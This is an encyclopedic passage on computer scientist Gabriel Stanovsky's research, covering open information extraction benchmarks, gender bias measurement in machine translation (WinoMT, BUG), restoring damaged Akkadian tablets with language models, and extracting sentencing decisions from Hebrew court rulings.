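# Gabriel Stanovsky: career and research

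## Who is Gabriel Stanovsky, and what was the doctoral work about?

Gabriel Stanovsky is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that analyse, translate or produce human language. Stanovsky's doctorate was about extracting facts from sentences. Later work covered gender bias in machine translation, the reliability of the tests researchers run on language models, and language models for archaeology, law and medicine.

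Stanovsky completed a BSc and an MSc at Ben-Gurion University, advised by Michael Elhadad, and then a doctorate under Ido Dagan in the NLP laboratory at Bar-Ilan University, which dates the degree to 2018. Stanovsky then did postdoctoral work in Seattle and, on a personal web page, names Luke Zettlemoyer at the University of Washington and Noah Smith at the Allen Institute for AI as advisers. Stanovsky still held the Seattle post in January 2020, according to the Technion's talk notice *Gabriel Stanovsky*, and later moved to Jerusalem. Steigman (2025), in *Hebrew University Researchers Awarded Prestigious 2025 Krill Prize for Scientific Excellence*, lists Stanovsky in the Hebrew University's Faculty of Engineering and Computer Science.

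Much of Stanovsky's career concerns measurement. NLP researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. For a system that extracts facts from text, precision is the share of its outputs that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it finds. Suppose a system returns ten statements, eight of them correct, and the answer key holds sixteen. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.62 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower number, so a system gains little by returning only a few safe answers or by returning every possible answer.

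### Open information extraction

Traditional information extraction starts from a list of relations, such as "born in" or "employed by", and searches text for instances of them. Open information extraction (Open IE) drops the list. It turns a sentence into short statements of who did what to whom, in the sentence's own words. *BenchIE* (2021), a later benchmark for the task, has a convenient example with two verbs: "Sen. Mitchell, who is from Maine, is a lawyer." An Open IE system should return two statements:

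- (Sen. Mitchell; is from; Maine)
- (Sen. Mitchell; is; a lawyer)

The middle element is the predicate, and the outer ones are its arguments. Coverage is wide because nobody has to foresee the relation. Stanovsky, Levy and Dagan observed in *Proposition Knowledge Graphs* (2014) that Freebase, a large structured database of the time, had no "cracked" relation and so could not record the fact that Alan Turing cracked the Enigma.

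That early position paper is mostly about the limits of Open IE. Systems at the time missed facts that a sentence conveys without a verb, as when "Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp" implies that Facebook acquired WhatsApp. They also did not link related statements. When Stanovsky and the two co-authors asked a public Open IE demo what "relieves headache" and what "treats headache", they got two different lists, whose top results seemed to agree only on caffeine and sex. They proposed a graph that links statements by meaning, for instance where one implies another.

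Stanovsky built PropS with Jessica Ficler, Dagan and Yoav Goldberg to handle the single-sentence half of that plan. The program starts from a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and uses rules to turn the tree into a graph of propositions. *Getting More Out Of Syntax with PropS* (Stanovsky, Ficler and colleagues, 2016) describes these rules. They fold auxiliary words into features, so "was elected" becomes one node, "elect", marked as past tense. They treat "the tall boy" and "the boy is tall" as carrying the same proposition. They also distinguish between sentences that look alike. "Hitchcock, who edited 'Rear Window', released Psycho" contains two independent facts, while "the director who edited 'Rear Window' released Psycho" contains one, because the clause only identifies the director. PropS uses 14 relation labels, compared with roughly 50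 in the original trees.

PropS brought a modest practical gain. On 905 multiple-choice questions about children's stories, a simple matching program answered 66.34 percent correctly with PropS graphs, 64.58 percent with dependency trees and 60.44 percent with plain word overlap. The difference between PropS and dependency trees is about 16 questions. The program was deliberately crude, so that any difference would come from the representation.

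dblp's *Gabriel Stanovsky*, a bibliography page, records several shorter papers from the same years on neighbouring problems, among them a port of an Open IE system from English to German (2016) and a method for predicting whether a text presents an event as having happened (2017).

### The 2016 benchmark

By the middle of the decade, Open IE had many systems but no agreed definition. Each team checked its own output by hand on a few hundred sentences, using its own guidelines. In *Creating a Large Benchmark for Open Information Extraction*, Stanovsky and Dagan (2016) tabulated these checks: 400 web sentences for TextRunner, 500 for ReVerb, and 300 of mixed origin for ClausIE. Most teams measured precision but not recall, because recall requires a complete list of correct answers, and none existed. Nobody could compare the results across systems or easily repeat the experiments.

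Stanovsky and Dagan first identified three principles that the existing systems shared. A statement must be something the sentence asserts, so "Sam succeeded in convincing John" yields (Sam; succeeded in convincing; John), and a system need not work out that Sam convinced John. Statements should be as small as possible without changing what is true, so a sentence about a company distributing "electronic and building products" yields one statement for each kind of product. A system should also aim to extract everything the sentence asserts, with no fixed vocabulary of predicates.

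Writing an answer key from scratch on these principles would have been slow, so they started from QA-SRL annotations, which already provided part of one. Luheng He, Mike Lewis and Luke Zettlemoyer had devised QA-SRL in 2015 as a way to annotate a sentence's meaning by asking and answering simple questions about each verb. The older practice, semantic role labelling (SRL), ties each verb to an entry in a specialist lexicon, whereas QA-SRL annotators only need to be able to read. For "Giles Pearman, Microsoft's director of marketing, left his job", an annotator writes "Who left something?" and gives two answers, "Giles Pearman" and "Microsoft's director of marketing". A second question asks what someone left, and the answer is "his job".

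The conversion to Open IE is mechanical. The program takes one verb at a time, skipping any verb inside another verb's clause because the sentence may not assert what that verb describes. It discards answers that consist only of a pronoun, then combines the verb with every possible choice of one answer per question. The number of statements is therefore the product of the number of answers to each question. In Stanovsky and Dagan's example, Barack Obama, "the U.S. president", "was determined to win the majority vote in ...". There are two answers to who was determined, "Barack Obama" and "the U.S. president", and two to what he was determined to do, one for each state, so "determined" yields four statements. The verb "win" yields none, because the sentence leaves open whether Obama won.

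Converting the whole QA-SRL collection produced 10,359 statements from 3,200 sentences of news and Wikipedia text, about 13 times as many as the largest earlier collection. To check the conversion, Stanovsky annotated 100 random sentences by hand, and the converted data matched these annotations with an F1 of 95.8.

Stanovsky and Dagan then tested six systems against the key. They counted a system's statement as correct if it agreed with the key on the grammatical head of each element, the main word of the phrase, so a dropped preposition did not count as an error. Most Open IE systems attach a confidence score to each statement, and a user who accepts only confident statements gets higher precision and lower recall. Stanovsky and Dagan therefore measured the area under each system's precision-recall curve. Open IE-4, which builds on semantic role labelling, had the largest area (54.02 on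 a scale of 100) and the best precision at nearly all levels of recall. ClausIE reached the highest recall, 81.38 percent. The Stanford system returned 20,527 statements, about twice as many as the key contains, and gave 94 percent of them full confidence, so users could not filter those statements by score.

### Extraction as word labelling

An answer key this large could also be used to train a system. Earlier extractors relied on hand-written rules or automatically labelled training data. In *Supervised Open Information Extraction*, Stanovsky, Michael and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network on labelled examples. Stanovsky did the work at Bar-Ilan, but the published paper also listed Seattle affiliations. Zettlemoyer was a co-author.

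Their main idea was to treat extraction as labeling each word. The system picks one predicate, say "born" in "Barack Obama, a former U.S. president, was born in Hawaii", and labels every word in relation to it. P marks the predicate phrase ("was born in"), A0 the first argument, A1 the second, and O a word that plays no part. A further mark, B or I, shows whether a word begins or continues a phrase. Here, both "Barack Obama" and "a former U.S. president" get the label A0, and "Hawaii" gets A1. The program again forms a statement from every combination of one phrase per argument slot, which gives two statements in this case. The slots follow the natural reading order of the statement, which can differ from the order of the sentence. For example, the system should turn "Theresa May plans for Brexit, on which the UK has voted last June" into (the UK; has voted on; Brexit; last June).

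The network, RnnOIE, is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory of what it has read; a bidirectional one does so from both ends. For word wᵢ and predicate head wₚ the input is

emb(wᵢ) ⊕ emb(pos(wᵢ)) ⊕ emb(wₚ) ⊕ emb(pos(wₚ)),

where emb is a list of numbers standing for a word, pos is its part of speech, and ⊕ joins lists end to end. Every word thus arrives with a copy of the predicate's features, so the network always has at hand which verb the labels concern. Three layers of 128 units process this input, and a final step turns the result into a probability for each label.

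The confidence score also comes from those probabilities. The authors tried several formulas, and the simplest did best on their development data. It multiplies the probabilities of all the B and I labels in a statement. If each label has a probability of 0.9, a four-word statement scores 0.66 and a ten-word one scores 0.35. The formula therefore favours short statements, which suits a task where statements should be minimal.

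The 2016 data covered only verbs, so Stanovsky and his co-authors added statements converted from QAMR, a collection of free-form questions that annotators had written about any word in a sentence. A grammatical parser found the predicate in a question such as "What was banned in the EU partly because it causes antibiotic resistance?", and the answer, "mercury filling", replaced "what". This produced 12,952 more statements, 38 percent of them built around nouns. They judged the new data too noisy for testing and used it only for training.

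The table lists each system's area under the curve, followed by its F1. OIE2016 is Stanovsky and Dagan's benchmark, and independent teams built the other three test sets.

| System | OIE2016 | WEB | NYT | PENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClausIE | .38 / .59 | .40 / .45 | .23 / .30 | .28 / .34 |
| PropS | .34 / .56 | .45 / .59 | .22 / .37 | .28 / .39 |
| Open IE4 | .42 / .60 | .45 / .56 | .24 / .38 | .28 / .43 |
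| RnnOIE, verb data only | .45 / .59 | .23 / .46 | .09 / .25 | .21 / .38 |
| RnnOIE, with QAMR data | .48 / .62 | .47 / .67 | .25 / .35 | .26 / .44 |

RnnOIE with the extra data ranks first on both measures on the two larger sets. On the small NYT and PENN sets (222 and 51 statements), it ranks first on one measure each. The same network trained on verbs alone (fourth row) did badly on every set that includes noun predicates, so much of the gain outside OIE2016 came from the data. Nouns were still difficult. Among 100 correct statements that every system had missed, 51 percent involved a noun or a noun made from a verb, such as "acquisition".

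### The benchmark's critics

OIE2016 became the standard test for Open IE, and other researchers began to examine it closely. Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam (2019) gave the fullest critique in *CaRB*. The critique was friendly. Mausam had co-written a 2015 paper with Stanovsky and Dagan, and *CaRB* thanks Stanovsky for discussions and for making the data and code available.

They found clear mistakes in the answer key. For "Butters Drive in the Canberra suburb of Phillip is named in his honour", one of the supposedly correct statements has "drive" as its verb, probably because the verbs in QA-SRL came from an automatic tagger. For another sentence, containing "the state containing only zeros can not occur", the key gives (the state containing only zeros; occur), which reverses the meaning and violates the benchmark's own first principle.

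The scoring program also had faults. It compared bags of words, so (ate; an apple; I) got full marks when the correct answer was (I; ate; an apple). A system could raise its precision by repeating a word. The program did not penalize long outputs, and earlier critics had shown that trivial programs could outscore real extractors. Some of these faults were in the released code but not in the 2016 paper. Stanovsky and Dagan describe matching by grammatical heads in the paper, but their online repository had replaced this with word overlap.

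CaRB kept 1,282 of the original sentences and replaced the answers. Crowd workers who had passed a training test wrote the new statements directly, with no conversion from QA-SRL. The new scorer compares predicates with predicates and arguments with arguments, and it checks every output against every entry in the key before choosing the best matches. For the sentence "I ate an apple and an orange", the key has one statement per fruit. The old scorer gave precision 1 and recall 0.5 both to a system that returned both fruits in one statement and to a system that found only the apple. CaRB gives the first system a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.57. It gives the second a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.87, which looks generous for a system that missed the orange. The second system gets partial credit because "I ate an" also appears in the statement about the orange.

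Two of the CaRB authors annotated 50 sentences themselves and measured both benchmarks' answer keys against those annotations. OIE2016 scored an F1 of 0.60 and CaRB 0.78. The OIE2016 score is far below the 95.8 from its original check, a gap Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to the laxer matching rule used in 2016. Each benchmark's own authors supplied the expert judgement, so neither check was independent, and the examples of wrong entries are harder to dispute than the scores.

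The errors affected how systems ranked. On OIE2016, the precision-recall curve of PropS, Stanovsky's own system, lay above that of ClausIE. On CaRB, PropS came last of five systems with an F1 of 0.319, against 0.450 for ClausIE. Bhardwaj and colleagues then showed both systems' output for 100 sentences to crowd workers trained on CaRB's guidelines. The workers preferred ClausIE on 69 and PropS on 15, with 16 ties. The reversal is only partial, though, because ClausIE's higher recall had already put it slightly ahead in the 2018 paper's summary scores on OIE2016.

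A second repair, Re-OIE2016, kept the test sentences of the 2016 benchmark and replaced the converted answers with manual annotation.

### From open extraction to schemas

Stanovsky later moved from Open IE to extracting information specified in advance. In *Publications*, he lists a 2024 paper with Fan Bai, Junmo Kang and three others, *Schema-Driven Information Extraction from Heterogeneous Tables*. In this approach, a person writes a schema, a description of the fields to fill, and a large language model (LLM) fills them from a table. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. F1 scores ranged from 74.2 to 96.1 out of 100. They aren't directly comparable with the 62 that RnnOIE reached on OIE2016, because a schema fixes in advance what counts as an answer, which Open IE researchers never agreed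 on.

Gabriel Stanovsky's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists LLMEvalDB (2025), a dataset built by extracting experimental results from research papers about LLMs.

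## How did Stanovsky measure gender bias in machine translation?

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses a test called WinoMT to count how often translation systems give a person the wrong gender. Stanovsky worked on the test as a postdoc in Seattle. It takes its answers from the source sentence, so it doesn't need a separate answer key like the one of ten thousand statements that Stanovsky and Dagan assembled for the Open IE benchmark.

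Translation exposes this kind of error because some languages require a speaker to specify gender where English does not. The English word "doctor" covers men and women, but Spanish has "el doctor" and "la doctora", Hebrew also has two forms, and a translator must pick one. Often another part of the sentence shows which form is correct. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. Working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing is called coreference resolution. A system that fails at it can still produce a fluent sentence, using whichever form of "doctor" was more common in its training text. In the abstract of the Technion talk of January 2020, Stanovsky gave this as an example of a wider tendency of translation models to make doctors male and nurses female, regardless of the rest of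 the sentence.

### The WinoMT procedure

The English sentences come from two 2018 collections, Winogender by Rachel Rudinger and colleagues and WinoBias by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. Both teams wrote their sentences to test coreference programs. Each sentence mentions two people by their roles and contains one pronoun. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020) give a pair of examples in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. If the ending is changed to "because he had good credentials", "he" is probably the secretary. People agree on such cases about 95 percent of the time, but the coreference programs of 2018 often linked the pronoun to whichever job fitted the stereotype.

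WinoMT joins the two collections into 3,888 sentences. A little over 1,820 have a male pronoun, about as many have a female one, and 240 have a neutral one. In 1,584 sentences the pronoun fits the job's usual gender in US labour statistics, as with a female nurse, and in another 1,584 it goes against it, as with a female doctor. The procedure has four steps:

1. The system under test translates every sentence into a language with grammatical gender.
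2. An alignment program, fast_align, learns from these translations which words correspond, and finds the translation of the English noun.
3. A program that analyses word forms reads the gender of the translated noun. In Spanish the article and the ending usually show it. In Arabic one letter, the ta marbuta, marks the feminine.
4. The scoring program compares that gender with the gender of the English pronoun.

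If a system translates the sentence about the operation with "el doctor" and "la enfermera", the aligner pairs "the doctor" with "el doctor" and the analyser identifies the noun as masculine. The English pronoun is feminine, so the sentence counts as an error. The nurse does not affect the score, since the English does not specify the nurse's gender. A correct translation would begin "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera". The mistake changes the meaning, and a Spanish reader may be unable to notice it because the Spanish pronoun "le" has no gender.

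The test requires no reference translations, so it takes little work to run on a new system. It is also somewhat noisy. When native speakers marked the gender in samples of translations, the automatic method agreed with them 87 percent of the time, while two speakers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Some errors are hard to fix. For example, Hebrew spells the male and female "baker" identically unless the writer adds vowel marks, and Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form.

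Stanovsky and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translated noun has the right gender.
- ΔG is the F1 score for male roles minus the F1 score for female roles.
- ΔS is the F1 score for stereotypical roles minus the F1 score for non-stereotypical ones.

Positive gaps mean a system does better on men or on stereotypes. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, add that large negative gaps are just as undesirable.

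Two hypothetical systems show why both gaps are necessary. On a test set that is half male and half female, a system that translates everyone as masculine is 50 percent accurate. Its F1 is 0.67 for men (recall 1, precision 0.5) and zero for women, so ΔG is 67 points. But its ΔS is zero, because men make up half of both the stereotypical sentences and the others. A system that always follows the stereotype is also 50 percent accurate, but its ΔG is zero and its ΔS is 100 points.

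### Results from 2019 and 2020

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN) on up to eight languages, and two academic models on one language each. The table shows 2019 results for two of the commercial systems. Each cell lists accuracy, ΔG and ΔS.

| Target language | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator |
|---|---|---|
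| Spanish | 53.1 / 23.4 / 21.3 | 47.3 / 36.8 / 23.2 |
| French | 63.6 / 6.4 / 26.7 | 44.7 / 36.4 / 29.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 / 32.9 / 21.5 | 39.8 / 39.8 / 17.0 |
| Russian | 37.7 / 36.8 / 11.4 | 36.8 / 42.1 / 8.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 / 43.6 / 10.8 | 41.3 / 46.9 / 11.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 / 7.9 / 37.8 | 48.1 / 14.9 / 32.9 |
| Arabic | 48.5 / 43.7 / 16.1 | 47.3 / 48.3 / 13.4 |
| German | 59.4 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 74.1 / 0.0 / 30.2 |

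ΔS was positive for every system in every language, and reached 47.3 for Amazon Translate in Hebrew. Microsoft's German system had the highest accuracy and performed equally well for men and women on average, but it still relied heavily on stereotypes. Microsoft's Arabic system came closer to translating everyone as masculine. Accuracies below 50 percent look worse than guessing partly because WinoMT counts a noun as wrong when the analyser cannot determine its gender. This happened with about 13 percent of Russian nouns in the 2020 evaluation.

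Stanovsky and colleagues then tried to counter these errors with stereotyped adjectives. They added "handsome" before nouns referring to men and "pretty" before nouns referring to women, and ran Google Translate again. Accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish, from 37.7 to 48.9 in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 in Ukrainian. One sentence uses "she" for a baker who "always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate had produced the masculine "el panadero", but with "pretty" added it produced the feminine "la panadera bonita". The experiment showed that a stereotyped adjective could lead the system to the correct gender when the pronoun had not. The method is not a practical remedy, because whoever adds the adjective must already know whom the pronoun refers to.

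In 2020 Kocmi and colleagues ran the test on 23 systems from the annual WMT translation competition. They added Czech and Polish, with hand-made lists of the male and female forms of each profession. Polish has no dictionary form for a female mechanic or veterinarian, though a translator can write "pani weterynarz", roughly "Mrs veterinarian". The systems produced a correct feminine for such words only 1.5 percent of the time.

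All 23 systems did better on stereotypical roles. Systems with higher BLEU scores, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, had smaller gaps between men and women (ΔG) but slightly larger stereotype gaps (ΔS). Kocmi and colleagues concluded that better systems rely more on stereotypes. But part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a weak system that makes nearly everyone masculine has little room for a stereotype gap. In Polish, zlabs-nlp had a ΔS of only 4.3, but its ΔG was 50.3 and its accuracy was 46.1 percent. Most users would prefer SRPOL, which had a ΔS of 27.6 but a ΔG of 12.0 and an accuracy of 71.2 percent. The most accurate system, at 83.6 percent in Czech, was trained on whole documents, which may have helped it link pronouns to people.

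A system can also get a gender wrong because it cannot identify whom the pronoun refers to. In *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023), Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues, including Stanovsky, adapted the WinoMT procedure to test that ability separately.

### Natural sentences

The main objection to WinoMT is that its sentences are artificial, as Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. A system may fall back on its defaults when a sentence is odd, such as one about a janitor who dislikes a baker, and do better on ordinary text. To address this problem, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), working in Jerusalem, collected 108,419 sentences that people had actually written. They presented the dataset, called BUG, in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*.

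To build the BUG dataset, Stanovsky and his colleagues wrote 14 grammatical patterns that tie a profession to a pronoun. One matches phrases like "an officer who distinguished himself". They then used a search engine for grammatical patterns to find matching sentences in Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 papers. About three quarters of the data came from Wikipedia. Men outnumber women three to one in BUG, and its sentences average 30.6 words, compared with 14.3 in WinoMT.

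Three publicly available translation models showed both gaps in all eight languages tested. The gender gap (ΔG) ranged from 14.8 to 55.2 and the stereotype gap (ΔS) from 12.4 to 24.3. Average accuracy was 69.9 percent, compared with 47.6 percent in earlier work, but Levy and colleagues attribute the increase to the BUG data, in which most people are men and most hold stereotypical jobs. The stereotype gap also grew with the number of pronouns in a sentence.

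BUG avoids the objection about artificial sentences, but its labels are less reliable. Annotators judged 85 percent of a sample of 1,700 labels correct. In "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right to make this decision", the pattern wrongly labels the physician as female. A system that chose a masculine form there would be marked wrong, although the English allows it. Such errors probably inflate both gaps somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for all of a gap that appears in every model and language, and in WinoMT's cleaner data too.

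BUG is also large enough for training. Levy and colleagues further trained SpanBERT, a coreference model, on the sentences that go against stereotype. The model's ΔS on hand-checked sentences fell from 6.0 to 2.9, while its accuracy dropped by one point to 64.1 percent.

### Causes and remedies

In 2019 Stanovsky and colleagues suggested that translation systems do better on sentences about men because training text mentions men more often. A rival explanation is that feminine forms are harder to produce because of how systems split words. A translation model has a fixed vocabulary and breaks rarer words into pieces called tokens. Feminine forms often have an extra ending, as in German "Mechanikerin", so they may need more tokens.

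In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), Eluz, Limisiewicz, Stanovsky and colleagues compared the two explanations for 40 professions in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Feminine forms split into more tokens, and professions with a larger difference in tokens tended to show a larger stereotype gap. But rare words both split into more tokens and get worse translations. After accounting for frequency, the team found no significant effect of splitting, though with so few professions they could have missed a small one. In a sample of the German training data, masculine forms of these professions were nearly ten times as common as feminine ones.

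They also retrained the model's word representations on equal numbers of sentences of the form "He is the [profession]" and "She is the [profession]". With the professions added to the vocabulary as whole words, German accuracy rose from 62.2 to 67.8 percent and ΔG fell from 9.6 to 1.1. However, the stereotype gap grew from 12.5 to 21.7, so the model had learned to use feminine forms more often but not to use them for the right people.

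Another remedy acts on the model's internal representations. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, and these lists carry traces of gender, so that "nurse" lies close to "receptionist". Researchers had devised several ways to remove the traces, but had mostly checked the lists themselves, without asking whether anything downstream improved. Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, a team that again included Stanovsky, applied three such methods to the open translation model OPUS-MT and scored it on WinoMT's non-stereotypical sentences. (Iluz and Eluz are two spellings of one researcher's name.)

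The gains were small and varied with the language and how the methods were applied. Accuracy rose from 57.7 to 61.9 percent in German and from 45.6 to 48.4 in Hebrew, but only from 41.0 to 41.2 in Russian, where more of the professions split into several tokens. Treating every token in the vocabulary garbled the translations. LEACE, one of the three methods, raised average accuracy from 48.1 to 53.8 percent when the team applied it at the model's output, but lowered it to 43.4 at the input. The 53.8 is hard to reconcile with the figures by language, which average only 50.5 even though they supposedly show the best result of any method. A manual check in Hebrew supports a modest gain for another of the methods. It changed 184 of 1,584 translations; 32 percent of those changes corrected the gender in question and 3 percent made it wrong.

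In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) independently tested one of the 2024 methods on OPUS-MT in four languages and found an even smaller effect. Accuracy on WinoMT changed by less than one point in each language, for example from 67.95 to 68.13 percent in Spanish. They also tested sentences with the pronoun "they", where either gender is acceptable and a fair system should produce both. For a mechanic called "they", the original models produced only masculine nouns in 128 attempts per language. After the method was applied, the Ukrainian model produced only feminine ones.

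### Translation by large language models

LLMs have since overtaken dedicated translation systems in general quality. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three seven-billion-parameter LLMs on WinoMT, translating from English to Italian. Llama2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama2 with further training on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses. The table compares them with mBART, an older translation model.

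The fifth column, "Both versions right", uses a stricter measure from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025). A translation counts as correct only if the system translates the noun correctly in both the "he" and "she" versions of the sentence, so a system can't score by matching a stereotype in just one of them. The last column gives the share of nouns translated as masculine when the pronoun is "they".

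| Model | Accuracy | Men | Women | Both versions right | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |

Extra translation data did not help. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy on women but lowered accuracy on men by eight points compared with Llama2. TowerInstruct still did no better overall than mBART. The last column should be interpreted with some caution because Italian conventionally uses the masculine for a person of unknown gender.

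These models are small, and Llama2 dates from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. There is less evidence on larger models. Manna and colleagues show two errors that ChatGPT made in September 2025, when it translated a male housekeeper as the feminine "la governante" and a female farmer as the masculine "il contadino". *ConGA* (2026), which labels gender in English and Italian by hand, also reports that LLMs default to the masculine when translating.

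Other researchers have applied the method to German text and to speech. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, built 288 test sentences in German, which marks the gender of most professions and should therefore be easier to translate. Google Translate still used the masculine "el gerente" (the manager) when translating one German sentence into Spanish. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, included a spoken version of WinoMT in a comparison of 22 speech translation systems and scored the results with the program Stanovsky had put online.

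### Gender among computer science authors

In Seattle, Stanovsky also co-wrote *Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship* (Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 11.8 million computer science papers published up to November 2019. Wang and colleagues estimated each author's gender from the first name as a probability, so someone called Taylor counts as 0.55 female and 0.45 male. They extended the trend since 1970 with a standard forecasting model and found that women's share of authorship would reach 45 percent, their threshold for parity, around 2124, or 2065 at the optimistic end of the 95 percent interval. Men and women wrote together only about 90 percent as often as chance would predict. The names yielded a gender for 62 percent of authorships, and East Asian names in Latin script are often ambiguous. A forecast of more than a century from fifty years of data is also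 fragile, and Wang and colleagues present the date as a sign of slow progress, not as a firm prediction.

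## What does the group at the Hebrew University do, and who has worked in it?

Stanovsky's research group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is called SLAB. According to the HUJI AI Hub page *Language and Cognition*, the group builds NLP models for real-world texts to help answer research questions in archaeology, law, medicine and other fields. This is difficult because some languages and fields have very little data, one model may have to handle many languages, and the documents often come in large collections.

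Several doctoral students name Stanovsky as an adviser. Lior, in *About me*, describes a PhD that uses language models to study human cognition and applies ideas from cognitive science to improve the models. Uri Berger is in a joint programme of the Hebrew University and the University of Melbourne, advised by Omri Abend, Stanovsky and Lea Frermann. Berger mostly studies why models that process both images and text often produce different output from people, and has recently begun studying text-based games of deception such as Mafia. Eliya Habba wrote a master's thesis under Stanovsky on court decisions in sexual violence cases. Habba is now a PhD student of Stanovsky and Renana Keydar, a scholar of law and digital humanities, and works on legal applications and on how to test language models. Itay Itzhak, a student at the Technion in Haifa advised by Yonatan Belinkov and Stanovsky, looks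 for flaws and human-like biases in language models.

### Missing signs in Akkadian tablets

Akkadian was the common language of the Middle East in the late Bronze and early Iron Ages. Scribes wrote it in cuneiform, wedge-shaped signs pressed into clay tablets, from about 2500 BCE to 100 CE. Parts of many tablets have broken or worn away, and scholars fill the gaps by hand, judging from the surrounding text. In *Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts* (2021), Lazar, Saret and colleagues built a program that suggests the missing signs. Koren Lazar did the work at the Hebrew University before moving to IBM Research, and the team included Assyriologists from the university's Institute of Archaeology.

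The texts came from Oracc, an international collection of about 10,000 tablets and 2.3 million signs that editors have transcribed into Latin letters. The editors write an x for each missing sign when they can tell how many are missing.

The program relies on masked language modelling, in which a computer hides some of the words in a text and a neural network learns to guess them from the words on both sides. Researchers normally use this training as preparation, because a network that has practised on a lot of text learns other tasks faster. Lazar and colleagues used it directly to restore missing text on damaged tablets. They hid signs that scholars could read, trained the network to recover them, and then applied it to the gaps.

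The network predicts one token at a time, and a sign can consist of several tokens. To fill a gap of two signs, the program builds up candidates token by token, keeps the most probable ones, and counts hyphens and spaces to know when it has produced two signs. With C as the surrounding text, the score of the candidate "a-na" is

p(a | C) · p(- | a, C) · p(na | a, -, C).

A million words of Akkadian is very little to learn a language from, so the team also tried multilingual BERT, a network already trained with masked language modelling on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, including Hebrew and Arabic, which are related to Akkadian. The table shows how often the right token was among a model's first five guesses. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right token is the first guess, 1/2 when it is the second, 1/3 when it is the third, and so on.

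| Model | Right token in top five | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM from earlier research, retrained | 59% | 0.52 |
| BERT trained only on Akkadian | 60% | 0.50 |
| Multilingual BERT, no Akkadian training | 67% | 0.60 |
| Multilingual BERT, further trained on Akkadian | 89% | 0.83 |

Surprisingly, the network in the third row, which had never trained on Akkadian, did better than the one trained only on Akkadian. Lazar and colleagues think that practice at guessing hidden words in other languages carried over to Akkadian, and helped more than training on a small amount of Akkadian text. They did not test whether Hebrew and Arabic helped more than other languages. The Akkadian-only network was deliberately small, which may explain part of the difference.

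The 89 percent figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since hyphens between signs count as tokens and are presumably easy to guess. For a whole sign, the right answer was among the first five suggestions about half the time, and longer gaps were much harder. The model did little better than plain multilingual BERT on decrees (76 percent against 73), which in Oracc are strings of unrelated short sentences with little useful context.

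Exact matching can also be too strict, because several completions may make sense. Two of the authors, both professional Assyriologists, therefore judged the output by eye. For each gap they saw five options in random order and marked each as plausible or not: three suggestions from the model, the original text and a random piece of Akkadian. On average they accepted at least one of the three suggestions for gaps of one or two signs, and about one suggestion for every two gaps of three signs. They rarely accepted the random text, but they sometimes rejected the original, so they probably underrated the model a little too.

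The judges were co-authors, although they did not know which options came from the model, and they looked only at royal inscriptions, one of the genres the model handles best. The program can save an editor time on short gaps, but a plausible suggestion isn't evidence of what the scribe wrote, so the editor still has to decide on the reading.

### Sentences and verdicts in Hebrew

Stanovsky's legal research began with the Association of Rape Crisis Centers in Israel. Critics often say that courts punish sexual offences too lightly, but nobody could check this systematically because Israeli judges state the punishment in ordinary prose. In *Automated Extraction of Sentencing Decisions from Court Cases in the Hebrew Language*, Wenger, Kalir and colleagues (2021) collected 1,043 sentencing decisions in sexual assault cases from 1990 to 2021 and tried to extract the prison term from each. Legal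 experts annotated, or supervised the annotation of, 100 of these decisions.

The task is difficult partly because Hebrew uses the same word, *ma'asar*, for time in prison and for a suspended term, which the paper calls probation. One judge imposed "48 months imprisonment", of which 30 were actual imprisonment and 18 conditional, so the program should return 30. Judges also cite punishments from earlier cases and repeat the punishment the prosecution requested.

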